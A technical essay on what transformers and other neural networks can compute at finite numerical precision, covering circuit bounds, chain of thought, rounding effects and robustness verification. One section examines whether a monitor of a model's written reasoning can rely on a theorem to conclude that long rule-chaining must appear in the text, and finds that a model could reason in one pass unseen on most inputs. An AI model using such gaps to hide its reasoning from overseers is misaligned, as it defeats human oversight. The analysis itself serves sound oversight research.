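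In Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, a unit with values between 0 and 1 can hold any count, but only with exact arithmetic. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav studied which recurrent networks can count when the hardware rounds numbers. One popular design, the LSTM, can add 1 to a stored number at each step, and their experiments showed that LSTMs learn to do so. Another, the GRU, keeps its numbers between −1 and 1, so it must fit every count into that range and soon runs out of distinct values.

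### Precision that grows with the input

In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinkovic and Pablo Barceló proved that a transformer with exact arithmetic and hardmax attention can simulate any Turing machine, producing one output for each of the machine's steps. Their proof assumes unlimited precision but uses little of it. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that about $\log_2 t$ bits are enough for $t$ steps, because the network mainly has to tell positions apart. A 2020 proof by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues needs far more, because their transformer simulates Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, which stores a whole tape in the digits of one number. For a million steps on a tape of 10,000 cells, the 2019 proof needs on the order of 20 bits and the 2020 proof on the order of 10,000.

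Both networks read their own output back in at every step. A transformer that answers in one pass can compute much less. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that if such a transformer stores each number in about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, TC⁰ circuits can compute everything it computes. A TC⁰ circuit has the same number of layers for every input length, and its number of gates grows at most polynomially with that length. It may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

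A number with $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible values, so multiplying two such numbers, or exponentiating one, is a lookup in a table of polynomial size. A few layers of gates can perform this lookup. Threshold gates can add $n$ numbers in a fixed number of layers, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit does too. A single program that uses little memory can output the circuit for every $n$, so the circuits cannot contain uncomputable advice.

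The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports the same limit for hardmax attention. In *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024), David Chiang extended it to precision that grows polynomially with $n$, though he concedes that computing with that many bits is impractical. So theorists can detect little gain from using more than $\log n$ bits of precision in a single pass.

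If the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows, the network also loses the ability to imitate threshold gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that the network's power falls to AC⁰, the class of similar circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates, which cannot tell whether most of $n$ bits are 1s. In a fixed-point format with eight fractional bits, for example, an equal weight of $1/n$ rounds to 0 once $n$ exceeds 512, so the network cannot average over a long input. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay show in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) that no fixed-precision encoder (a transformer in which every position sees the whole input) can recognise strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s at every length.

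Writing out intermediate steps can make up for low precision. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that at fixed precision, $T$ written tokens give a transformer the power of a circuit with about $T$ gates, each of which may itself be a small AC⁰ circuit. A short chain adds nothing, because a chain of $\log_2 n$ tokens that are each 0 or 1 has only $n$ possible values, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. By the same result, transformers with polynomially many tokens and a new network for each input length can compute everything in P/poly.

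| Bits per number, for $n$ tokens | Written tokens | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, or about $\log n$ | At most AC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | None | At most TC⁰ |
| Polynomial in $n$ | None | At most TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Polynomially many | Every problem in P |
| About $\log t$ | About $t$ | Any Turing machine, for $t$ steps |

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) distinguishes constant, logarithmic and polynomial precision. These classes are too coarse to help anyone choose a number format, because 4-bit and 32-bit networks both count as constant precision.

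### A fixed window has finitely many states

A deployed transformer has fixed weights, a fixed number format and a fixed context window. If the program always picks the token with the highest score, the contents of the window determine the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, the length GPT-3 had in 2020, there are about $50{,}000^{2048}\approx2^{31968}$ possible contents, so the model either stops or eventually repeats a window and loops. The window is its only memory of earlier text and holds about 4 kilobytes, however many bits each weight has.

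Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of Turing completeness do not concern a fixed transformer. Among the published proofs they reviewed, all those about transformers that scale with the task let the context window grow, and only two of them keep the precision constant. Such proofs describe a family of networks, one for each input length, like a circuit family.

What a fixed transformer can do on longer inputs depends on the program that feeds it text. Cui and colleagues compare several such programs:

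- *Summaries.* When the window fills up, the model replaces its contents with a short summary and reads on. Everything it knows about the earlier text has to fit into the window, so the system is a finite automaton. It cannot check whether an arbitrarily long text repeats itself exactly, or whether a sum of arbitrarily long numbers is right.
- *A queue.* The program stores the whole text outside the model. At each step the model reads the tokens at the front, the program deletes the first one, and the model's new token goes to the back. The text never gets longer, so the system has as much memory as the input takes up. It can do exactly what a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input, even with a window of two tokens.
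- *A queue with two new tokens per step.* Now the text can grow, and the system can simulate any Turing machine.

Cui and colleagues also warn that connecting a transformer to a program that can run Python makes the whole system Turing-complete, whatever the transformer does. A claim about an assistant with tools may therefore provide no information about its network.

### Spreading a position over many numbers

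The next step is to find how many bits the network needs for a given window size. The older constructions use few layers and store each position in a few high-precision numbers. In a 2024 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, the network represents position $i$ by the list $(i,1,-i,-1)$, scaled to length 1. It can read the tape at position 61 because the score between a list and itself is 1 and the score between any two different lists is lower.

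For positions 60 and 61, the exact score is about $1-3.7\times10^{-8}$, and one rounding in binary32 can shift a number by about $6\times10^{-8}$. Brösamle and Eckstein checked when rounding first makes a wrong position win:

| Format | First failure |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | Position 7 confused with 6 |
| binary16 | Position 8 confused with 7 |
| binary32 | Position 61 confused with 60 |
| binary64 | Position 7,875 confused with 7,874 |

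The gap between neighbouring positions shrinks like $1/(2i^4)$, so the code needs roughly four times as many bits as writing down $i$. This still counts as logarithmic precision, but 32 bits stop being enough within the first hundred positions.

Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction writes the position in binary, with one number for each digit. Every stored value is −1, 0 or 1, so each needs only a few bits, but the network has to be wider and deeper. The transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token per step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the head's movement. At regular intervals it also writes out the head's position. To produce the next token, it copies the last position it wrote out, adds the movements since then layer by layer, and searches the earlier tokens for the latest one that wrote at the resulting position. The search halves the range at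 each stage, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length.

This construction starts with hardmax and then replaces it with softmax. In a model with 128 entries per query, the best score exceeds the next by at least $1/\sqrt{128}\approx0.09$, which is far too little for softmax to single out one token among thousands. Multiplying the queries and keys each by 13.3 raises the gap to about 15.7. Each wrong token then has at most $e^{-15.7}$, or about one six-millionth, of the right token's weight, so in a window of 65,536 tokens the wrong tokens together get at most about 1% of the weight. A small ReLU network after each attention layer moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, which removes softmax and rounding errors before they can build up. The gaps in the stack code for recurrent networks serve the same purpose.

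Four fraction bits are enough for the attention weights and one is enough for the other values, while bfloat16 has seven. Its range becomes a problem only when attention is spread evenly over so many tokens that each weight falls below $2^{-126}$, the smallest normal bfloat16 number. That takes a window of about $8.5\times10^{37}$ tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein conclude that bfloat16 is sufficient for their constructions at all practical context sizes.

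The network's size limits the simulation long before its precision does. For a window of $2^r$ tokens, the construction needs about $16+5r$ layers. GPT-3's 96 layers allow $r=16$, which gives a window of 65,536 tokens and a simulation of at least about 8,000 steps. A window of $2^{126}$ tokens would take about 646 layers. The machine must also be small, because each of its possible transitions takes up one unit in a ReLU layer. A machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states has 49,000 transitions, which would nearly fill one of GPT-3's ReLU layers of 49,152 units.

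### A test of precision against size

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what training finds, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard backtracking search on difficult Sudokus. Some models wrote out the whole search as one chain of thought. Others summarized the search about every 512 tokens and continued from the summary alone.

A model with six layers and 19 million weights learned the search well with summaries. Without them, a model of the same size trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens failed well before that length. Raising the activations from bfloat16 to binary32 made almost no difference. Adding two layers, for a total of 25 million weights, gave near-perfect accuracy up to 16,384 tokens.

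Numbering 16,384 positions takes 14 bits, more than the 8 significant bits of bfloat16 and fewer than the 24 of binary32. If the model had kept each position in a single number, the switch to binary32 should have helped. The result supports the idea that trained transformers spread such information over many numbers, but it comes from one task and mostly from single training runs. Training the six-layer model 2.5 times as long improved it on shorter searches, and Brösamle and Eckstein say that they would need longer runs with other settings to conclude that six layers are too few.

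A larger model that used summaries was trained on searches of at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, whose searches take 1 to 9 million tokens. Hard and easy Sudokus need about the same amount of memory for this search, so each stretch between summaries looks much like the ones in training. A system with finitely many states can carry out a very long computation if the memory it needs stays small.

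### When one bit decides

*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) gives a much finer result than the circuit classes do. The task is to decide whether two strings $y$ and $z$ of $2p-1$ bits are equal. A transformer with one layer and one head can do this with $p$ bits of fixed-point precision, but no such transformer can do it with $p-1$. The limit is therefore 15-bit strings at 8 bits of precision and 7-bit strings at 4 bits.

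The proof that $p-1$ bits are too few is a counting argument. The tokens of $y$ come before those of $z$. Once the chip has added up the terms for $y$, it keeps only two running totals from them, the numerator and denominator of the softmax-weighted average. With $p-1$ bits each, the totals have at most $2^{2p-2}$ combinations, but there are $2^{2p-1}$ possible strings, so two different strings $a<b$ must produce the same totals. The network then gives the same answer for $(a,b)$ as for $(b,b)$, although only the second pair consists of equal strings.

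To solve the task with $p$ bits, Chakrabarti and colleagues choose weights so that the numerator compares the first halves of the strings and the denominator compares the second halves. Each comparison gives a known total if the strings match, and a different total or an overflow if they do not. The construction needs an input layout that repeats some bits, and a promise that $y$ is at most $z$ when both are read as binary numbers.

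By the counting argument, a layer with $H$ heads, $d$ numbers per value and $p$ bits of precision cannot compare strings of more than $H(d+1)p$ bits. A layer like GPT-3's, with 96 heads and 128 numbers per head, can pass on up to $96\times129\times8=99{,}072$ bits at 8-bit precision, or about 12 kilobytes, and half as much at 4 bits. Few tasks come near this limit. The limit also depends on the precision of the running totals, and much hardware adds 8-bit products in a 32-bit total, which raises it further. Chakrabarti and colleagues have no corresponding bound for several layers.

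They also trained a one-layer, two-head transformer in binary32 on the equality task, then quantised it. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Format | Limit $H(d+1)p$ | 100-bit strings | 15-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | 320 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 12-bit integers | 120 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| 8-bit integers | 80 | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| 6-bit integers | 60 | 71.2% | 86.5% |
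| 4-bit integers | 40 | 58.7% | 72.4% |

Accuracy falls as precision falls, but the theoretical limit explains only part of the drop. The 8-bit network is past its limit on 100-bit strings, so it must get some pair wrong, yet it scores 94%. The 4-bit network is well inside its limit on 15-bit strings but scores 72%, or 78% after further training at low precision. Training and quantisation evidently lost much more accuracy than the format required. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why quantised language models do worse on tests of paraphrase and similar tasks. This explanation seems doubtful for models with many layers and hundreds of numbers per position.

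### One network for inputs of every length

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, ask whether one transformer with fixed weights can match a Turing machine on inputs of every length. They allow chain of thought and, unlike Cui and colleagues, an unlimited context window. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to show that no transformer can do this at any fixed precision.

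Rounding eventually makes a typical modern transformer fail on the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on. Modern transformers usually mark the distance between two tokens by rotating the queries and keys through an angle. Rounded angles repeat after some number $C$ of positions. In a long enough sum, either the softmax denominator overflows to infinity, which sets the attention weights to 0, or the terms from extra copies of "+1" round to 0. In both cases, adding $C$ more copies of "+1" doesn't change the output, so the model gives the same total for two different sums.

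The proof needs extremely long sums. With six decimal places, $C$ can be as large as about 6.3 million, and each layer can need around $6\times10^{18}$ copies. The overflow rules are also simpler than those of a real chip, where a long running total of ones stops growing instead of becoming infinite. A real network probably also fails to compute such sums exactly, but the proof does not show when.

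Qiao and colleagues also study exact arithmetic. A trained model's parameters are fixed, so its attention scores are bounded, and each token in an input of $n$ tokens gets an attention weight of at most order $1/n$. For example, if the one relevant token's score exceeds every other score by 10, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. In a transformer with $L$ layers, changing one token changes the final scores by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$. Changing one digit in a long calculation can change the whole answer but barely changes these scores, so the model's lead for the right token eventually drops below any fixed margin.

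If no margin is required, so that the right token only has to come out slightly ahead, Qiao and colleagues prove that training reaches a fully correct network with probability zero. The proof assumes that training draws weights from a continuous distribution and that the model has few acceptable ways to write out each solution. They point out that neither exact-arithmetic result carries over to finite precision. Rounding sets a smallest possible lead, which later layers can amplify, and allows only finitely many networks, so a correct one could have a positive probability. These impossibility theorems apply only to the idealised network, and an impossibility result for a deployed network would need a separate proof.

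In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for exact arithmetic by multiplying the attention scores in the formula by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With a score lead of 2, the relevant token has $n^2$ times the weight of each other token, so it gets more than 99.9% of the total weight among 1,000 tokens and a larger share among a million. Their networks also mark the relative positions of tokens, using marks that the proof fixes in advance. Without these marks, the simplified language they use to write the networks cannot express a test for palindromes. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the simulation takes exponentially many written steps and a number of bits proportional to the machine's running time. Qiao and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the ordinary formula with exact arithmetic is enough.

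### Adding an external memory

A fixed transformer becomes Turing-complete when a program gives it unlimited memory and calls it repeatedly. Qiao and colleagues build an agent of this kind from two transformers and simple text tools. The memory holds the Turing machine's tape, with the current state written between two markers at the head's position. In each round, one transformer checks whether the machine has stopped. A search tool then copies out the state and the symbols on either side of it, the other transformer writes the replacement, and another tool puts the replacement back into the memory.

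The tools only find, replace and delete text, so the transformers contain all of the machine's rules. The number of bits of precision they need depends on how many states the machine has, not on the length of the input. As in a Turing machine, the rules are separate from the memory, so a user can add memory without changing the transformers.

Qiao and colleagues compared single answers with this kind of agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. For GLM4.5-air, one of three models they tested, the agent raised accuracy from 72.9% to 83.4%. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures to follow the required format, including answers that hit the length limit, rose from 11 to 90. At 30 operators the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model, but on short expressions it was sometimes worse, since each extra call is another chance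 to make a mistake. The experiment supports breaking long calculations into steps, but it does not test the theorem about precision, because 30 operators is far below the lengths in the proof and a single answer could use only 1,024 tokens.

### Why the results do not conflict

| Result | Same network for every length? | Bits per number | Text or memory it can use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
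| Merrill and Sabharwal | Same design, but precision grows | About $\log n$ | The input, in one pass | At most TC⁰ |
| Chakrabarti and colleagues | No, one layer for one length | $p$ | The input, in one pass | Compares strings of $2p-1$ bits, but not with $p-1$ bits |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | No, longer runs need a larger network | Almost constant | Its own written steps | Simulates a Turing machine up to a chosen limit |
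| Cui and colleagues, with summaries | Yes | Fixed | One window | A finite automaton |
| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer | Yes | Fixed | Unlimited window | Not Turing-complete |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | Yes | Fixed | Unlimited external memory | Turing-complete |

Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem shows that a transformer can compute the sum of a million ones in bfloat16, and that a larger one can do the same for a billion ones. Qiao and colleagues prove that no single transformer of fixed precision gets every such sum right, however large it is. Their agent handles every length because its memory grows while the network stays the same size. Chakrabarti and colleagues' limit applies only to a single layer that answers at once, so it does not cover any of these systems.

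### One claim and the four questions

Someone who monitors a language model's written reasoning might want to rely on the claim that the model cannot work through long sets of if-then rules without chain of thought, so any such reasoning must appear in the text. A theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal seems to support this claim. It concerns Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. This problem is among the hardest in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, which they assume without proof, a transformer with logarithmic precision cannot solve every case in one pass.

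The theorem allows the weights and inputs to be any numbers of about $\log n$ bits. This includes formats with a fixed number of bits, so in this respect the theorem applies to the deployed network.

*Are the operations exact?* The proof covers rounded arithmetic, because it treats every operation as a function on short strings of bits. But "cannot" means only that the network fails on at least one input. A model could get 99.9% of rule sets right in a single pass without contradicting the theorem, and the monitor would miss nearly all of its reasoning.

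As the input length $n$ grows, each number needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits, as many as it takes to keep a count. The task is hard because the fixed number of layers, rather than precision, limits how many deductions the network can make one after another. A quantised model and its 32-bit original face the same theoretical limit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect only one of them to need chain of thought.

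The theorem assumes that one fixed network handles inputs of every length. A deployed model accepts inputs only up to some length, and a finite table of answers belongs to both TC⁰ and AC⁰, so the theorem does not show that such a model must fail at the task. It also gives no length at which a particular model must start to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their result applies only to large enough inputs and does not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when $n$ is small.

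To use the claim, the monitor would have to measure how many chained rules this model can follow in a single pass, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The test must also ensure that the model answers in one pass, because the theorem no longer applies once the model can read even its own earlier output.

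## Checking what rounding adds to or removes from a network

Rounding is a nonlinear operation, so a deployed network can compute some functions that the idealised network cannot. It also loses others, because low precision can leave it with too few bits for a task. An argument from architecture, such as "this network is linear, so it cannot do X", may therefore hold for the idealised network but not for the deployed one.

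### A linear network that computes XOR

A network with no activation function, or with the identity function as its activation, only multiplies by weights and adds. In exact arithmetic, any stack of such layers is equivalent to a single layer and cannot compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Any such network $f$ satisfies $f(0,0)+f(1,1)=f(0,1)+f(1,0)$, whereas for XOR the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

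Consider a network with two layers that adds from left to right in bfloat16:

$$u=x_1+x_2,\qquad v=x_1+x_2+256,\qquad \text{output}=u-v+256.$$

| $x_1+x_2$ | $v$ in exact arithmetic | $v$ in bfloat16 | Idealised output | Deployed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 257 | 256 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 258 | 258 | 0 | 0 |

The idealised network outputs 0 for every input, but the deployed network computes XOR. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 257 is halfway between two of them and rounds to 256. In binary32, the same weights give 0 for every input, but replacing 256 with $2^{24}$ makes the network compute XOR again. The bfloat16 network also outputs 0 for every input if the chip adds 256 to $u$ before it subtracts $v$.

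### A linear network trained to use rounding

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an early experiment of this kind by Jakob Foerster. It used underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero. The smallest positive binary32 number with full precision is $2^{-126}$, about $10^{-38}$. The format can also represent smaller numbers, called denormals, with less precision, but some software replaces them with zero to save time. TensorFlow, the library Foerster used, did so after every operation except matrix multiplication.

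Near zero, this makes even short sums depend on the order of addition. In units of $2^{-126}$, for example, the exact sum of 2.5, −1.6 and 1 is 1.9. Adding the first two gives 0.9, which becomes 0, so the total is 1. Adding the last two first gives −0.6, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5.

Foerster's network divided the totals of its first layer by $2^{125}$, so any total smaller than 1/2 became 0. A unit with two inputs and weights of 0.4 then computes a logical AND, because one active input gives 0.4, which becomes 0, and two give 0.8, which stays nonzero.

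The network had three layers and no activation functions, and its task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Training it by backpropagation gave 92% accuracy on test images. Backpropagation calculates derivatives by the rules for exact arithmetic, so it does not account for the underflow. Foerster also trained the network with evolution strategies, which makes random changes to the weights, runs the network and moves the weights towards the changes that lowered the loss. This raised test accuracy to 96.7%.

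Foerster had to choose the scale deliberately, and the numbers inside ordinary networks are nowhere near $10^{-38}$. The effect also depends on the hardware. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used library PyTorch, AMD's MI200 chip replaces denormals with zero in its 16-bit matrix instructions, while other supported AMD chips do not.

### From one rounding error to any function

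Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, proved that rounding gives linear networks far more than XOR. Take any rule that assigns a floating-point output to every floating-point input up to about an eighth of the format's largest number. Some four-layer network with the identity activation matches it exactly on all those inputs. In outline, the construction has four steps, shown here with bfloat16 numbers:

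1. *Widen a gap.* Add 258 to a number and then subtract it again. Zero stays 0. But 1 becomes 259, a tie between 258 and 260, which goes to 260, so the result is 2. Adding and subtracting 516 turns 2 into 4, and so on, while 0 never moves.
2. *Build a step.* To separate a number $y$ from the next larger one in the format, shift $y$ to 0 and widen the gap until the larger number reaches a ceiling of $2^{127}$. Rounded addition never reverses the order of two numbers, so all larger inputs end up at the ceiling too. A mirror-image series of additions merges $y$ and everything below it. Only two values are left, and further additions turn them into 0 and 1.
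3. *Detect one input.* One step function tests whether $x\ge y$ and another whether $x\le y$. Their sum is 2 if $x=y$ and 1 otherwise. Adding 256 and subtracting it turns 1 into 0 and leaves 2 unchanged.
4. *Fill in a table.* Build a detector for every possible input, scale each to the output wanted there, and add them all up.

The constants must enter the sum one at a time, because 258 and −258 cancel if they are added to each other first. In the construction, units with constant output supply them. The second step is notable even for networks with activations, because an idealised ReLU network is continuous and can only approximate a jump.

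A related result in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) is that programs that only add and multiply floating-point numbers can compute anything that a floating-point program that always halts can compute.

The network in step 4 is a lookup table, so its size grows with the number of possible inputs. Hwang and colleagues show by counting that this growth is unavoidable. A network with $N$ bfloat16 weights can compute at most $2^{16N}$ functions. Two bfloat16 inputs have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, and each can map to any bfloat16 output, so a network that can represent every function of two inputs needs roughly 4.3 billion weights. Networks with exact arithmetic also need a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

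### What rounding takes away

Some networks can compute less when their arithmetic is rounded. In exact arithmetic, networks with cosine activations can approximate any continuous function. Hwang and colleagues prove that the rounded versions cannot give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number in the format if they must also accept moderately large inputs. The cosine function is so flat near zero that it rounds to 1 for both inputs. A large weight could separate the two inputs, but it would make the larger inputs overflow to infinity, whose cosine is NaN.

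Rounding also changes the depth a network needs. An idealised ReLU network can approximate any continuous function with two layers. Park, Park and Hwang show in *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks* that three layers are necessary and sufficient for a floating-point ReLU network to represent every function from lists of $d$ floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers. The minimum width is between $2d$ and $2d+4$ units.

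### Attention that detects word order

An attention layer adds up one term per token, and exact sums do not depend on order. If the tokens carry no position information and every position sees the whole input, an idealised transformer is therefore permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. For example, it gives the word "man" the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

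Park and colleagues prove that a floating-point transformer can distinguish these sentences. In their proof, the chip adds the terms from left to right in a single format. Suppose one head gives "dog" the term 1.0078125, the first bfloat16 number above 1, and gives each of the other two words 1.015625, the second. The exact total is 3.0390625 in any order. If "dog" comes last, the first two terms add up exactly to 2.03125, and the final sum is a tie that rounds down to 3.03125. If "dog" comes earlier, the first addition is a tie that rounds up, and the total is 3.046875. So the total shows whether "dog" comes last.

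Repeating this for every set of three tokens reveals the whole order, except for which of the first two tokens came first. Rounded addition of two numbers gives the same result in either order, so no floating-point transformer of this kind can distinguish the two orders. For sequences of any fixed length whose tokens are all different, these transformers can represent every function whose output stays the same when the first two tokens are swapped.

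Long inputs with repeated tokens cause the opposite problem. A permutation-equivariant function depends only on the token at each position and on how often each token occurs, so the network has to count. In bfloat16, a running total of ones gets stuck at 256. Adding 1.0078125 instead gives a different total for each count up to 383, because sums between 256 and 512 round up to the next even number. The total then stays at 512. If a sequence has at most 766 tokens, at most one kind of token can occur more than 383 times, and the network can compute that count from the others. For $p$ stored fraction bits, this argument covers every length up to $6\cdot2^p-2$.

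On sequences of $9\cdot2^p$ or more tokens, transformers of this kind cannot compute some permutation-equivariant functions. In bfloat16, one example uses a sequence of 384 copies of token A followed by 768 copies of token B, and a second sequence in which the last A is changed to a B. The running total has stopped changing by the 383rd A, so the missing A makes no difference. The total stops changing again before the Bs run out, so the extra B makes no difference either. Every head in every layer therefore gives the unchanged tokens the same results for both sequences. As a result, no transformer of this kind, however large, can output at every token whether the number of As is even.

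| Format | $p$ | Represents every permutation-equivariant function up to | Fails on some from |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 3 | 46 tokens | 72 tokens |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 766 tokens | 1,152 tokens |
| binary32 | 23 | 50,331,646 tokens | 75,497,472 tokens |

The theorems do not settle the lengths in between. The upper limits also do not apply directly to language models, which mark positions. If each token carries its position as an extra number, all tokens are different, and the network can represent every function of the sequence. But the older method of adding position numbers to the token's own numbers loses information through rounding. In bfloat16, adding 1 to either 0.001 or 0.002 gives exactly 1, so the original number cannot be recovered as it could with exact addition. A language model's tokens are long lists of numbers, so rounding would rarely make two of them identical.

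### What happens on real hardware

The order-detection proof assumes that the chip rounds every partial sum to the same format. According to PyTorch's documentation, however, multiplications of 16-bit matrices typically add up their terms in binary32 and round at the end, though some newer GPUs may round a few of the intermediate totals to fewer bits. PyTorch's basic attention routine converts 16-bit inputs to binary32 for the whole calculation. The order of the additions varies between chips and routines, and the same input can give slightly different results when processed alone and in a batch.

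Adding in binary32 changes each of the examples differently:

- *Word order.* The three terms add up to exactly 3.0390625 in any order, which rounds to 3.03125 in bfloat16. The signal disappears, although other numbers that use up the bits of binary32 might bring it back.
- *Counting.* Let A contribute 1 and B contribute −1/2, with equal attention weights. Apart from that common weight, the two sequences of 1,152 tokens give totals of 0 and −1.5, which bfloat16 can easily tell apart. The impossibility proof no longer applies.
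- *XOR.* The network still works. The total 257 is exact in binary32, but the chip stores it as 256 before the second layer uses it.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, extended the result about representing any function to sums computed in any order. The order must be known in advance, because the weights depend on it, and every partial sum must round to the same format. They also allow library activations with small errors, as long as the format has at least 7 fraction bits. In binary32, for example, they found that library versions of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had errors of up to 9 times the spacing between neighbouring numbers.

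Two experiments with trained models suggest that rounding breaks symmetries in practice. *Set-LLM* (2025) presents a language model that provably ignores the order of certain inputs. At low precision, reordering these inputs caused small differences that added up from layer to layer. The researchers saw no such differences in 32-bit arithmetic.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) describes a version of LLaVA, a model that works with images and text, modified so that the order of its inputs should not matter in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, the modification raised the share of predictions that stayed the same after reordering from 49.33% to 93.33%. About one prediction in fifteen still changed, probably because of rounding.

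### Representable is not the same as learned

These experiments show that rounding acts as noise, but not that training learned to use it. Ordinary training seems unlikely to do so, because backpropagation gets no useful signal from rounding. In the XOR network, the contributions through $u$ and $v$ cancel, so backpropagation calculates a zero gradient for $x_1$, even though changing $x_1$ flips the deployed output. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that floating-point networks can represent almost any function together with its gradients as software calculates them. This proof, too, is about which weights exist and doesn't cover whether training finds them.

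Foerster's experiment is the main reason for caution. Evolution strategies adjust weights based on the deployed network's outputs, so they can find weights that depend on rounding. Any method that chooses between versions of a network by running them could do the same, though Foerster chose the scale to make the effect easy to find.

### Bounding what rounding can do

A bound on how far rounding moves the output can extend an argument about a network's architecture to the deployed network. For example, a linear network in exact arithmetic satisfies $f(0,0)+f(1,1)=f(0,1)+f(1,0)$. If rounding moves each of the four outputs by at most $\epsilon$, the two sides differ by at most $4\epsilon$. For XOR, the two sides differ by 2, so the rounded network cannot compute XOR exactly if $\epsilon$ is less than 1/2.

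Suppose the two-layer network above has no weight or bias larger than 1. Its totals stay below 8, and adding up the worst rounding errors in bfloat16 gives $\epsilon\approx0.08$. The linearity argument then rules out XOR. With a bias of 256, a single rounding can shift a total by 1, and the argument fails. A reviewer therefore needs to know the largest intermediate values as well as the architecture.

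The margin of the final decision matters just as much. If the outputs only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold by a margin $m$, the same calculation shows that a linear network can achieve this only if $\epsilon$ is at least $m$. With no margin, an arbitrarily small rounding error could be enough. If a later layer multiplies the output by 100, an error of 0.08 becomes 8, so the bound has to cover every step up to the final decision.

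*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) criticises the common practice of proving a result for real numbers and allowing for a small error at the end. The accumulated error can grow without limit as inputs get longer, so an error bound of this kind should include the maximum input length for which it holds.

Claims about symmetry can be supported without bounding the rounding error. One tested version of the modified LLaVA sorts the candidate inputs by a hash of their content (a short code calculated from it), performs the attention calculation in that order and then restores the original order. If the rest of the computation is deterministic and treats each input separately, reordering the inputs cannot change any sum, whatever the number format. The symmetry claim then depends on the software using this order every time, which a reviewer can check in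 the code.

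## Carrying a robustness proof over to the running network

A classifier is robust at an input $x$ if it gives the same label to every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. There are too many nearby inputs to test one by one, so engineers use verifiers, which are programs that analyse all of them at once. Most verifiers analyse the idealised network, so we still have to show that their proofs hold after rounding.

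### How a verifier works

A verifier tries to prove that the correct class has the highest score across the whole region of allowed inputs. The smallest lead that it can prove is the certified margin. Take a tiny network whose input $x$ may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One hidden unit computes $\max(x,0)$, another computes $\max(1-x,0)$, and the lead of the correct class is their sum minus 0.85. The two units always add up to 1, so the lead is always 0.15. There are three main ways to prove that it stays positive:

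- *Constraint solving.* The verifier turns the network into equations and inequalities and asks a solver for an allowed input where the lead is zero or less. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is robust. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, depending on the sign of its total, so $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ combinations. The problem is NP-complete.
- *Bound propagation.* The verifier calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. Both hidden units lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the lead between −0.05 and 0.35. This is quick but proves nothing here, because it ignores the fact that one unit rises when the other falls. Refined versions carry formulas in $x$ instead of plain ranges. The $x$ and the $-x$ then cancel, and the bound is 0.15.
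- *Branch and bound.* The verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the units lie between 0.4 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 0.6, so the lead is at least 0.05. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof.

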